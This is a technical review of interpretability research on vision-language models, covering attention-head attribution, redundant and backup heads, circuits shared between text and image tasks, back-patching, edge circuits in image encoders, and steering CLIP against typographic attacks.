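Testing individual heads instead of whole layers should show which parts of a stage matter. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tries this on ten VLMs with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. Each model had to name the main object in a photograph in one word. The experiment used 200 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, each with a single main object that the model named correctly.

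Each head was ablated by replacing the keys and values it reads from the image tokens with averages over 100 other photographs. The head could still read the text but received no information specific to the picture. The score was the logit of the right answer minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and the model with every head ablated scores 0.

Ablating single heads revealed very little. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the score. The model must use some heads to get information from the image, since ablating all of the heads removes that information. Kim and colleagues suspected that the work is spread over many heads, and that the remaining heads compensate when one is missing.

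### Head attribution

They therefore ablated many heads at once, in random combinations, and used regression to work out what each one contributes. They call this head attribution, and it has three steps for each photograph:

1. Ablate a random 75% of the heads and record the score. Repeat this 10,000 times.
2. Fit a linear model to 80% of the runs, to predict the score from which heads were intact.
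3. Check the predictions on the other 20%.

The linear model is

predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + b

where xₙ is 1 if head n is intact and 0 if it is ablated, θₙ is the estimated contribution of that head and b is a constant. If three heads have contributions of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, b is 0.05 and only the first and third are intact, the predicted score is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45.

The linear model fit well. Its R², the share of the variation in the score that it explained, averaged at least 0.77 in every VLM and reached 0.92 in the smallest. But the method takes a lot of compute, about 0.81 GPU-hours per photograph on LLaVA-1.5-7B, or about 160 for all 200 photographs.

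The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for nearly every photograph, others only for certain kinds of object. Similar heads tended to matter for photographs of similar objects. A head's contribution had no clear relation to how strongly it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing.

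### More heads for completeness than for faithfulness

Kim and colleagues then built circuits by adding heads in order of estimated contribution. They counted how many heads it took for faithfulness to exceed 0.8, and how many for completeness, the score of the model without those heads, to fall below 0.2. Head attribution needed fewer heads to reach each threshold than ranking by attention to the image, ranking by single ablations or choosing at random.

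Overall, completeness required significantly more heads than faithfulness, and the gap was larger in larger models. This is strong evidence that the heads' contributions do not simply add up. If they did, heads worth 0.8 would leave exactly 0.2 for the others, and the same circuit would reach both thresholds. If a circuit reaches 0.8 and the rest of the model still scores well above 0.2, some of what the circuit does can also be done by the rest. Kim and colleagues attribute this overlap to redundant heads, of which larger models seem to have more. The regression results also support this, since R² was lower in the largest model of each family than in the smallest.

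Requiring completeness as well as faithfulness would therefore give a much larger circuit for naming objects than requiring faithfulness alone. The difference matters for any analysis that uses the smaller circuit. For instance, Kim and colleagues kept only the heads needed for a faithfulness of 0.8 and found that the image information goes to the last token and the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, with almost none going to the question's own tokens. Letting only the last token and the turn-start tokens receive it preserved 98% of the circuit's score in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and between 82% and 99% across the ten models.

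This appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that most of the information passes through the question. The difference in tasks may explain it, because "What is the main object in the image?" names no specific object, such as a door or bed, that the model could link to a region of the picture. But Kim and colleagues had also ablated every head outside the circuit before the test. If some of those heads normally carry information to the question's tokens, the test could not have detected them.

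### Three heads that locate objects

Earlier in 2025, an overlapping group of researchers reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied visual grounding, the task of finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes. They report that three "localization heads" are enough, out of the hundreds or more attention heads in a typical VLM.

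They selected the heads by two criteria. The first is the attention sum, the total attention weight from the last text token to all the image tokens. They discarded heads below a threshold, which was 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The second is spatial entropy, which measures how scattered the attention is. They marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped neighbouring marked patches into areas and calculated

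H = −(P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + …)

where each P is one area's share of the marked patches. If all the marked patches form one area, H is 0. Two areas of equal size give log 2, or about 0.69, and many scattered areas give a higher value. For each of 1,000 image–phrase pairs, they noted the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and then ranked heads by how often they appeared.

To locate an object, Kang and colleagues smoothed the attention maps of the top three heads, summed them and drew a box around the strongest region. They tested this on RefCOCO, a standard set of photographs with phrases that each refer to one object, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one. On the validation set, 86.5% of the boxes were correct using three heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 87.2% using three from LLaVA-1.5-13B. Shikra-7B, a VLM trained specifically to produce boxes, scored 87.0%.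 The best earlier method without such training scored 65.0%.

Both criteria were needed. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the attention sum alone gave 23.9% correct boxes and spatial entropy alone gave 31.3%. Using more heads did not always improve results. On the related task of outlining the object, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.3 with one head, 74.2 with three and 65.4 with five.

### Why an attention map is not a circuit

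The two findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues looked for the heads a model needs to name an object, while Kang and colleagues looked for heads from which an outside observer can read the object's location. Kang and colleagues derived their boxes from the attention maps rather than from the model's own answer, and they did not ablate the heads in their main experiments. The model might locate the object equally well in dozens of other heads whose maps are harder to read, or it might answer just as well without these three.

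Both papers name individual heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so their results can be roughly compared. The top two localization heads are heads 24 and 13 of layer 14. Kim and colleagues list the five heads that contributed most for each of three example photographs (a dog, a boat and a doughnut), and neither localization head is on any of the lists. This fits their broader finding that a head's attention to the image is a poor guide to its importance, although three photographs are a small sample and the tasks differ.

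A head's attention weights determine where it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what it passes on. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately in four VLMs shown several images at once. "Pointer" heads attend to the image that the question is about. "Writer" heads have outputs from which a small trained network can identify that image. The top 100 heads under each criterion had only 35 to 47 in common. Ablating heads that met both criteria had the most consistent effect on the models' answers, while the effect of ablating heads that met only one was harder to distinguish from that of ablating random heads.

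Which tokens researchers read the attention from also matters. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) chose sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by their attention to the relevant part of an image, then blocked those heads from reading the image. As a control, they blocked random heads from the same layers in the same way. Blocking heads chosen by attention from the words of a request, such as "Find the truck.", lowered the right answer's probability by about 0.12, while blocking random heads barely changed it. Heads chosen by attention from the prompt's last token were no more necessary than random ones. Kang and colleagues also read attention from the last text token, though they used a different score, so this result raises doubt about localization heads without settling the question.

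Attention maps can still be a good way to find candidates for a circuit. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of VLMs that compare two images, selected heads that attend from one image to the matching region of the other. Blocking that attention in all the selected heads together lowered accuracy on synthetic squiggles by 15.2 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 24.2 points in InternVL3.5-8B, more than blocking it in nearly all random groups of heads from the same layers. On comparisons that depend on meaning, the effect was at most 3.6 points. The heads were therefore necessary for comparing squiggles but nearly irrelevant to comparisons based on meaning, although the selection procedure was the same.

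### Removing vision heads from PaliGemma

Shanbhag and colleagues also ablated heads that they had chosen by attention. They ranked PaliGemma-3B's heads by average attention to the image tokens and switched off the top 5, 10 and 20. A second VLM then judged whether the model's captions and its answers to questions were accurate:

| Vision heads removed | Accurate captions | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
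| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Captions became steadily worse, but answers were as accurate without the top 20 heads, about a seventh of the decoder's 144, as with them. The small rise in the middle of the last column is probably noise, since the study used only 100 to 200 samples, which gives a standard error of 3 to 5 points at 68% accuracy.

Shanbhag and colleagues treat the results as causal evidence that these heads matter. This is reasonable for captions but not for answers. Other heads may be able to supply what a short answer needs, while a caption may depend on more of the picture. Alternatively, the model may often be able to guess the answer from the question alone. When more heads were removed, its wrong answers tended to be plausible guesses that did not match the picture. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the loss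 in captions would be more convincing if compared with the effect of removing 20 random heads from the same layers.

### Two heads that can replace each other

A small example shows how redundancy affects both the search for a circuit and the meaning of "minimal". Suppose a VLM is counting three bananas, and heads A and B can each carry the count from the image to the last position. One copy is enough. If a and b are 1 when the head is intact and 0 when it is ablated, the score for "3" is

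score = a + b − ab

Suppose a model's score is a + b − ab, where a and b are 1 when heads A and B are intact and 0 when they are ablated. The score is 1 if at least one head is intact and 0 if both are ablated. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests single heads would conclude that neither matters. Attribution patching would also miss both heads, because the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 while B is intact, and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − a, which is 0 while A is intact.

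| Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness (0 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |

Head A alone is a minimal faithful circuit. So is head B, which illustrates the non-uniqueness that theory predicts. But neither head gives a complete account, because the model can still count the bananas without it.

The pair is complete, but the strict definitions of minimality exclude it. It is not even quasi-minimal, because the circuit still passes after losing either head. It does meet Wang and colleagues' looser 2022 definition, which requires only that removing each head has a noticeable effect once some other heads are gone.

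Head attribution would find both A and B. If each head is ablated at random in 75% of runs, A makes a difference in the 75% of runs where B is ablated, and the regression gives each head a contribution of 0.75. If each were ablated in only 12.5% of runs, the contributions would be 0.125. This helps explain why Kim and colleagues got their smallest circuits when they ablated more than half of the heads at a time.

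The example also shows a limit of the method. The linear model has an R² of 0.86 here, similar to the values for real VLMs, even though either head can fully replace the other. It predicts a score of 1.56 for the intact model, whose true score is 1. A linear model can therefore fit runs with most heads switched off well even when the heads are completely redundant, so a good fit does not show that their contributions add up in the intact model.

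Redundancy varies between VLMs. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies pictures that conflict with what a model has learned about the world, and identifies heads that push towards the answer that fits this learned knowledge. Qwen-VL 7B had 21 such heads. Of the answers that changed when the researchers ablated the whole group, 85.5% did not change when they ablated any one head alone. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and head 7 in layer 15 accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Single-head tests can therefore work reasonably well in one VLM and miss most of a mechanism in another.

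### Self-repair and conditional co-ablation

Heads A and B could be redundant in two ways. Both might always supply the count, or B might supply it only when A doesn't. Interpretability researchers use the term "self-repair" when other components change their behaviour to compensate for an ablated one. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are the best-known example.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well backup heads compensate for removed heads in the name-completion task. The intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main name-copying heads reduced this gap by only 0.28, because the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

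They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head on any measurement of the two heads in the intact model, including their activations, gradients and single ablations. They therefore measure each head twice:

score of a head = size of its effect with the main heads removed − size of its effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is the average squared change in the output logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. In the banana example, with A as the main head, ablating B has no effect in the intact model but lowers the score from 1 to 0 once A is ablated. B's score is therefore positive, while an irrelevant head has no effect in either condition and scores 0. The subtraction also prevents heads that are always important from being counted as backups.

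In GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation ranked a known backup head above another randomly chosen head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model scored 66.5%, compared with 50% for chance. The result depended on removing the right heads first. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%.

They also tested whether the recovered heads carry out the repair. After removing the main heads, they held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond to the loss. The right name's lead then fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

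Gong and colleagues measured incompleteness as the difference between how much the full model and the circuit lose when the main heads are removed. Adding the eight heads to the circuit reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding random heads gave 0.50. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal, without the subtraction, reduced it further, to 0.18. But that method was worse at picking out the known backups, and ablating the heads it chose disturbed the model's output on unrelated text much more. A low incompleteness score can therefore come from adding heads that are important in general, without identifying the ones that compensate for the removed heads.

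These experiments all used text-only models. In all eight other models tested, circuits completed with conditional co-ablation did better than circuits completed with random heads. Against a stronger control, which used the next most likely heads of the same type, they did better in only five. The computation would be manageable for a VLM. With 784 heads and a 20-head circuit, the method needs 1,530 forward runs per image, compared with 10,000 for head attribution. However, it can only find backup heads for a circuit that researchers already have, so they would first need to find the main heads by another method.

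## Circuits of attention heads and neurons for matched image and text tasks

A circuit made only of attention heads leaves out the MLP blocks, which do much of a model's computation. Nikankin and colleagues built circuits from whole attention heads and single MLP neurons, each at one token position, to explain why VLMs are often less accurate on a task when given an image than when given the same data as text. Gemma-3-12B, for instance, counted objects correctly in 89.3% of written lists but 73.4% of pictures.

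Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B were each tested on five tasks, with matched text and image versions. In the counting task, the model receives either a list of seven words, such as "cup" and "tree", or a picture of the objects, and must say how many there are of one kind. In the arithmetic task, it receives a calculation such as 56 + 14 as text or as a picture of the printed characters. The other tasks ask for the colour of an object in a row of four, a fact about a person or landmark, and the mood of a scene. The text version was sometimes harder. For example, Pixtral-12B counted correctly for 66.1% of pictures but only 49.3% of lists.

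### Scoring and selecting components

For each prompt, Nikankin and colleagues picked a random counterfactual prompt and estimated the effect of patching each component:

score = |(a′ − a) × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ + g₅) / 5|

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. Each g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the component's activation, measured on a blend of the input embeddings e (original) and e′ (counterfactual). The i-th blend is e′ + (i/5)(e − e′), which is four-fifths counterfactual for i = 1 and identical to the original for i = 5. Because the score is an absolute value, components that work against the right answer can also rank highly.

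*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) developed this method, attribution patching with integrated gradients, on the text-only model GPT-2 small. Ordinary attribution patching measures the gradient only on the original prompt, so it misses both redundant heads with the score a + b − ab. If both activations rise from 0 to 1 in step with the blend, the five gradients for each head are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so attribution patching with integrated gradients detects both heads.

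Nikankin and colleagues ranked the components by their average scores over 75% of the prompts. They kept the top 0.1%, then 0.5%, 1%, 2% and so on, and tested each circuit on the remaining prompts, replacing all activations outside the circuit with counterfactual ones. For each task, they chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

Keeping the shortest top-ranked list that passes guarantees at most quasi-minimality, the weakest of the four forms that Hadad and colleagues define. It does not guarantee local, subset or cardinal minimality. Even quasi-minimality is uncertain here, because the list grew in batches of up to 1% of all components, so removing only the last component may not make the circuit fail. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search gave more faithful circuits of connections than selecting the connections with the highest scores.

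### Larger circuits for images

The circuits contained 7% of components on average for text and 15% for images. The sizes listed for individual tasks average slightly less, about 5% and 13%:

| Task | Text: Qwen / Pixtral / Gemma | Image: Qwen / Pixtral / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 5% / 7% / 5% | 8% / 20% / 20% |
| Arithmetic | 1% / 6% / 2% | 3% / 7% / 5% |
| Colour by position | 2% / 5% / 2% | 8% / 20% / 7% |
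| Factual recall | 2% / 5% / 5% | 8% / 20% / 20% |
| Mood of a scene | 2% / 20% / 10% | 10% / 20% / 20% |

Nikankin and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of image tokens, since covering more positions takes more position-specific components. This explains why the image circuits have more components, but not fully why they take up a larger percentage of the total. If every head and neuron is counted once per position, extra tokens also increase that total. The percentage may be larger because the relevant information is spread over many image patches.

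Some of the image circuits are probably larger than the 80% rule requires. No size in the table falls between 10% and 20%, although Nikankin and colleagues describe a search in steps of one percentage point. For factual recall from images, the 20% circuits in Pixtral and Gemma had faithfulness scores of 94.6% and 92.8%, so smaller circuits might well have reached 80%.

### Overlap between text and image circuits

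To compare the two circuits for a task, Nikankin and colleagues divided each into sub-circuits for the data, the question and the last token. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both sub-circuits divided by the number in either. Because neurons far outnumber heads, they calculated IoU separately for each and averaged the two. An image patch has no exact counterpart in a text, so at the data positions they compared which heads and neurons appeared, regardless of position.

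Large circuits overlap more by chance, so they adjusted the result using random circuits of the same sizes:

normalised IoU = (IoU − random IoU) / (1 − random IoU)

Suppose two sub-circuits each contain 100 of 1,000 candidates and share 40. Their IoU is 40/160 = 0.25. Two random sets of that size would share about 10, for an IoU of 10/190, or about 0.05. The normalised value is (0.25 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.21.

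On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the question positions and 38% at the last token. The low overlap at the question positions is the most surprising, because the question's wording is nearly the same in both versions. Gemma's circuits were also largely separate, even though its decoder was trained on images and text together from the start.

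These percentages probably make the circuits look more separate than they are. A component just inside the cut-off for images and just outside it for text counts as unshared. Unequal circuit sizes also limit the IoU, and the normalisation does not correct for this. If a text circuit containing 5% of components lay entirely inside an image circuit containing 20%, the IoU would be only 0.25. A maximum of 100% is also unrealistic, since Chen and colleagues found that two searches for the same task in GPT-2 can return quite different circuits.

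A high overlap can be misleading too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports an IoU of 0.62 to 1.00 between the circuits for any two tasks in the text-only Gemma-2 models under one scoring method. The circuits for Boolean logic and for completing a sentence with the right name were identical, although the tasks have little in common.

### Exchanging sub-circuits

Different components can do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether sub-circuits are interchangeable. For a written counting prompt, they kept the text circuit's components at the data positions and the last token, but used the image circuit's components at the question positions. They replaced the activations of all other components with counterfactual ones. They also did the reverse for image prompts and averaged the two faithfulness scores. The exchange only changes which components stay intact and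 does not transfer activations between formats.

They scaled faithfulness so that 0 corresponds to using random components in the exchanged part and 1 to the original circuit. Exchanging the components at the question positions or the last token had little effect, but exchanging those at the data positions lowered faithfulness to the random level on every task. They conclude that the model processes written and pictured data differently but uses functionally equivalent components to read the question and produce the answer.

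This is good evidence that a list of components can mislead about their function. A researcher who saw only the 12% overlap might conclude that the model processes the question in two different ways. However, the exchange does not show that the unshared components do the same job. The shared 12% might account for most of the effect at the question positions, so that exchanging the rest changes little. Repeating the exchange without the shared components would distinguish between these explanations.

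*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with speech instead of images, in two language models that accept audio. Exchanging components again did little harm at the question positions and the last token, but a lot at the data positions. The overlap was much higher than with images, at 0.54 to 0.68 for the question and 0.66 to 0.89 for the last token. In Ultravox, one of the two models, it exceeded 0.40 even at the data positions, where the sub-circuits were not interchangeable. The functional result therefore holds for audio, but the structural separation seems to depend on the model and the type of input.

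In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM with a two-layer decoder to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones in pictures of Go boards. The attention heads it needed for the two kinds of counting did not overlap in 73.58% of cases. From this, they infer that the model has no common representation of number.

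Finding separate heads does not prove this, because different heads could perform the same function. The model's behaviour is better evidence, since it counted 50 to 99 characters perfectly but never gave the right number for 50 to 99 stones, so its skill with text did not carry over to images. Yet it could often judge whether a picture and a text contained the same number of items in that range, which suggests some connection between text and image counting. Pang and colleagues found a similar gap between text and image counting in the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B, but they compared heads only in the small model.

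*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared directions in the residual stream instead of shared components. The study gave Gemma4-12B calculations as text and as images, and trained 22 directions for each format at the last token in layer 43 of 48. Swapping two runs' coordinates along these directions usually swapped their answers too. For the same operation, directions learned from one format had only 53.2% of the normal effect in the other. This rose to 91.4% after a fitted rotation and change of scale, but a random rotation did not work.

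The model thus represents numbers from text and images in nearly the same arrangement, but along partly different directions. This fits with the low overlap, since neurons that respond to one set of directions may respond weakly to the other. It fits less well with the finding that exchanging sub-circuits barely reduces performance, which would require components chosen for one format to work in the other. The exchanged sub-circuits may contain many components that work for both formats, which would reconcile the results, but this is uncertain because the experiments used different models and units.

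### Back-patching

Since the main difference was at the data positions, Nikankin and colleagues looked at how image tokens change from layer to layer. They compared each image token with every token of the matching text, kept the highest similarity and averaged the results. The similarity rose slowly through the layers. They suspected that image tokens come to resemble text only after their information has already moved to later positions.

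Nikankin and colleagues' remedy was back-patching, which *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had introduced for text-only models that answer questions in two steps. They ran the model once and recorded the image tokens' vectors at a later layer. They then ran it again with those vectors inserted at an earlier layer, so that the following layers could work with the more developed version. They copied vectors from one, three or five neighbouring layers at a time, without extra training.

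Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between image and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen to 17.8 points for judging mood in Pixtral. Repeating the procedure several times usually reduced accuracy, perhaps because the vectors became too different from the layers' inputs during training.

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best for each model and task. The image version of counting had at most 383 prompts, which gives a standard error of more than 2 points, so a gain of a few points could be due to chance. Results on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, are more convincing. On 3,000 questions, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points in the three models, although the researchers again searched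 for the best layers.

Back-patching also gives the model more computation, which might help by itself. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched text prompts, whose data tokens need no alignment with text. The gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but text accuracy was often already high, leaving less room to improve.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found no such benefit for factual recall in three LLaVA models. They used questions that each VLM got wrong but its original language model got right when the person or place was named in text. Back-patching corrected 13% of these answers, compared with 16% for copying MLP outputs from the original language model into the VLM's early layers at random positions. Choosing the positions by attribution corrected 35%. They argue that these VLMs recognise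 the person or place too late to use the early MLP blocks that recall facts. They tried only one fixed range of layers per model, so searching over ranges might have improved the back-patching result. Still, Nikankin and colleagues also saw little gain on factual recall.

It is also unclear how much image tokens need to change. In PaliGemma-3B, Shanbhag and colleagues found that early image-token vectors could stand in for late ones, but inserting them into the middle layers made the output diverge more, by 0.89 on average compared with 0.20 for the late layers. Some of the processing before the middle layers therefore seems to matter. This is compatible with back-patching, which improves what the earlier layers receive and does not require layers near the end to use the image tokens.

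Cho and colleagues tested back-patching in the audio models by pairing speech with contradictory text. It raised the share of answers that followed the speech from 35% to 46%, where 50% would mean no preference. Because the inputs conflicted, the increase points to greater reliance on the speech more than to better understanding of it.

### What position-specific neurons reveal

Treating each position separately made the main finding possible. Otherwise, a head that matters at both the image and the last token would be one component, and researchers could not swap it at one position while keeping it at the other. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that position-specific circuits of connections are also more faithful than ones that don't distinguish positions.

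Using finer units can also change whether two circuits appear to be the same. Venhoff and colleagues scored whole attention and MLP layers in Gemma-3-12B, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. They found that factual recall depended on early layers at the tokens for the person or place and on middle-to-late layers at the last token, whether the model received a name or a picture. Nikankin and colleagues found almost no shared heads or neurons at the data positions on the same kind of task. Both findings can be right, because text and images may use different neurons within the same layers.

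The circuits are precise but hard to interpret. In a model with 500,000 MLP neurons, an image of 300 tokens gives 150 million neuron-position pairs, and 15% of those is more than 22 million, too many to describe individually. The circuits narrow down where the computation happens but do not explain step by step how the model counts. They also start from the image tokens, so they leave out the image encoder, and the 80% rule allows up to a fifth of the measured performance to be missing. Nikankin and colleagues did not test completeness, so other components might be able to do the same work.

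Researchers who want to describe individual components usually study fewer of them. *Counting Circuits* treats finding a complete circuit as intractable because VLMs are so large and have backup heads. The study patched one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, found that 43 of 784 heads mattered for counting dots, and grouped important heads by role, such as extracting visual features or collecting the count. The result is easier to understand, but it does not show that the 43 heads are enough for counting. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) finds the important heads first and then scores neurons in relation to them, which narrows the search for neurons.

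The prompt format also limits the findings. Every answer had to be a single word or number, and the attribution scores reflected only its first token. For 56 + 14, the circuit therefore explains only the "7" in "70". Juan and colleagues found directions in Gemma4-12B that barely affect the digit the model is about to write but influence the one after it. When two numbers had the same first digit, swapping one for the other along these directions changed the next digit to the expected one in 77.6% of cases. A circuit scored only on the first digit could miss components that hold the rest of the answer.

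Prompts also had to follow a fixed template, so that each position always held the same kind of token. In the text version of factual recall, the word "Consider" and the name together had to be exactly five tokens long, and scene descriptions were cut to 20 tokens. Without this alignment, averaging scores by position would mix unrelated words. But a circuit found this way may not carry over to a differently worded question, and in text-only models the important neurons can vary even between examples of one task. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* offers a partial solution for text, using schemas to compare positions across more natural sentences. Photographs are harder to align, since the same object can cover different patches in each one.

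## Circuits made of connections in image encoders

Nikankin and colleagues' circuits list the heads and neurons that matter for a task, but they don't show which of these components use each other's output. Circuits made of edges, the connections between components, show this and also let researchers separate the different uses of a single component's output. Suppose head A in an image encoder responds to stripes, and its output helps one later component recognise zebras and another recognise deckchairs. Ablating A damages both abilities. A researcher who wants only the zebra circuit can keep A's edge to the first component and cut its edge to the second.

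This is possible because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. To cut an edge, researchers replace one sender's term in one receiver's sum with the value from a counterfactual run. If A contributes 3 on a zebra photograph and 0 on the counterfactual, and everything else adds up to 2, a receiver with an intact edge from A gets 5. In the same run, a receiver whose edge from A has been cut gets 2. (Real outputs are vectors, but the arithmetic is the same.)

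The drawback is the number of edges. Nearly every component can send output to every later one, so the total grows with the square of the total number of heads. Doubling both the layers and the heads in each layer gives about 16 times as many edges. Testing every edge exactly takes one forward pass per edge, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports around 10,000 edges even in GPT-2 small.

### Merging the inputs to attention

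In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) present their method, Vi-CD, as the first to find edge circuits in vision transformers. They tested it on two image encoders, ViT-B and OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. ViT-B sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with the vector for each class name, and it doesn't generate text.

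The nodes of the graph are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output. Vi-CD gives each attention layer one shared input node. The heads still send their outputs separately, but an earlier component's output now reaches either all the heads in a layer or none of them. For models of two sizes, this gives the following totals:

| Model | Edges with separate head inputs | Edges with shared inputs |
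|---|---|---|
| Image encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads | 11,611 | 2,041 |
| VLM decoder with 28 layers of 28 heads | 320,307 | 23,577 |

Merging reduces the number of edges so much because most edges run between attention heads. In the text-only models that *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines, these edges make up 95–96% of the total. Żukowska and colleagues estimate that merging divides the number of edges by about the number of heads per layer. This estimate is right for edges into attention layers, but merging leaves edges into MLP blocks unchanged, so the overall reduction is about half as large.

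Merging also loses some of the precision that makes edges attractive. The circuit no longer shows which of a layer's 12 heads uses the information, and a researcher can't cut the connection to just one head.

### Pruning one edge at a time

To find the circuit for a class such as "zebra", Żukowska and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take 128 zebra photographs that the model classifies correctly.
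2. Make a counterfactual of each by removing the zebra and filling the gap with plausible background.
3. Start with all the edges, and replace what one edge carries with its counterfactual value.
4. If this changes the score for "zebra" by less than a set threshold, cut the edge for good. Otherwise restore it. Then go on to the next edge.
5. Run the model with only the remaining edges intact, and measure how often it still answers "zebra".

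Żukowska and colleagues adapted the procedure from ACDC, which Chen and colleagues describe as judging each cut by the change in the model's whole output distribution. Żukowska and colleagues use the right class's score instead because it is closer to the decision a classifier makes. The threshold limits the damage from each cut but not the total damage, so they tuned it separately for each class to keep over 80% of the performance. Like other single greedy passes, the search doesn't guarantee that the final circuit is minimal in any of the four senses that Hadad and colleagues define.

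On ViT-B, circuits with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total, reached nearly perfect accuracy. Żukowska and colleagues compared these circuits with ones from random pruning and from two gradient methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient with respect to the receiver's input. The same sender can therefore score highly for one receiver and near zero for another.

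EAP did little better than random pruning. EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, did better but needed far more edges than Vi-CD to reach the same accuracy, whether it averaged gradients over 3, 5 or 10 points. On OpenCLIP, every method except Vi-CD had low accuracy until it kept a much larger share of the edges.

Żukowska and colleagues base their claim of circuits "up to 10x sparser" on these accuracy curves, where EAP-IG is the strongest competing method. All the methods searched the same merged graph, so the result is good evidence for Vi-CD as a search method. It doesn't show that edges give smaller or better circuits than heads or neurons, which the comparison didn't include. Vi-CD also uses much more computation than EAP-IG, because it tests every edge at least once, while EAP-IG needs only a few passes in total.

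The accuracy measure is also lenient. Every test photograph for the zebra circuit shows a zebra, so a circuit that always answered "zebra" would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and testing them on photographs of both. The merged circuits distinguished the classes without further training, but neither this test nor the single-class one measures completeness.

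### Circuits for similar classes

Circuits for similar classes had more edges in common. The circuits for two corgi breeds, Pembroke and Cardigan, shared many more edges with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which overlapped most with those for rifles and assault rifles. This suggests that the encoder reuses some connections for related objects. Such reuse is easier to see with edges than with a list of heads, because each head may be used for many classes.

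Circuits for the same class also varied. Żukowska and colleagues searched 20 times per class, using a different sample of photographs each time. Two circuits for the same class typically had an IoU of 0.6 to 0.8. About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy in the model, but part of it may come from the search, as with ACDC in GPT-2.

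### Steering against misleading text

CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which words placed in a picture change how the model classifies it. For example, it may classify an apple as an iPod if someone tapes a note with the word "iPod" on it to the apple. To find the edges responsible, Żukowska and colleagues treated the picture with text as the original and the same picture without text as the counterfactual. They used 13 words that worked well as attacks, such as "espresso".

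For each component that sends along an edge in the circuit, they calculated v, the average difference between its normalised outputs with and without the text. On new pictures, they then removed the part of the component's output h that points in this direction:

steered h = h − α × max(0, c) × v, where c = (h · v) / (v · v)

Here α sets the strength of the steering. Outputs that point away from v stay the same.

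| Placement of the text | Successful attacks | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large overlay | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small overlays | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

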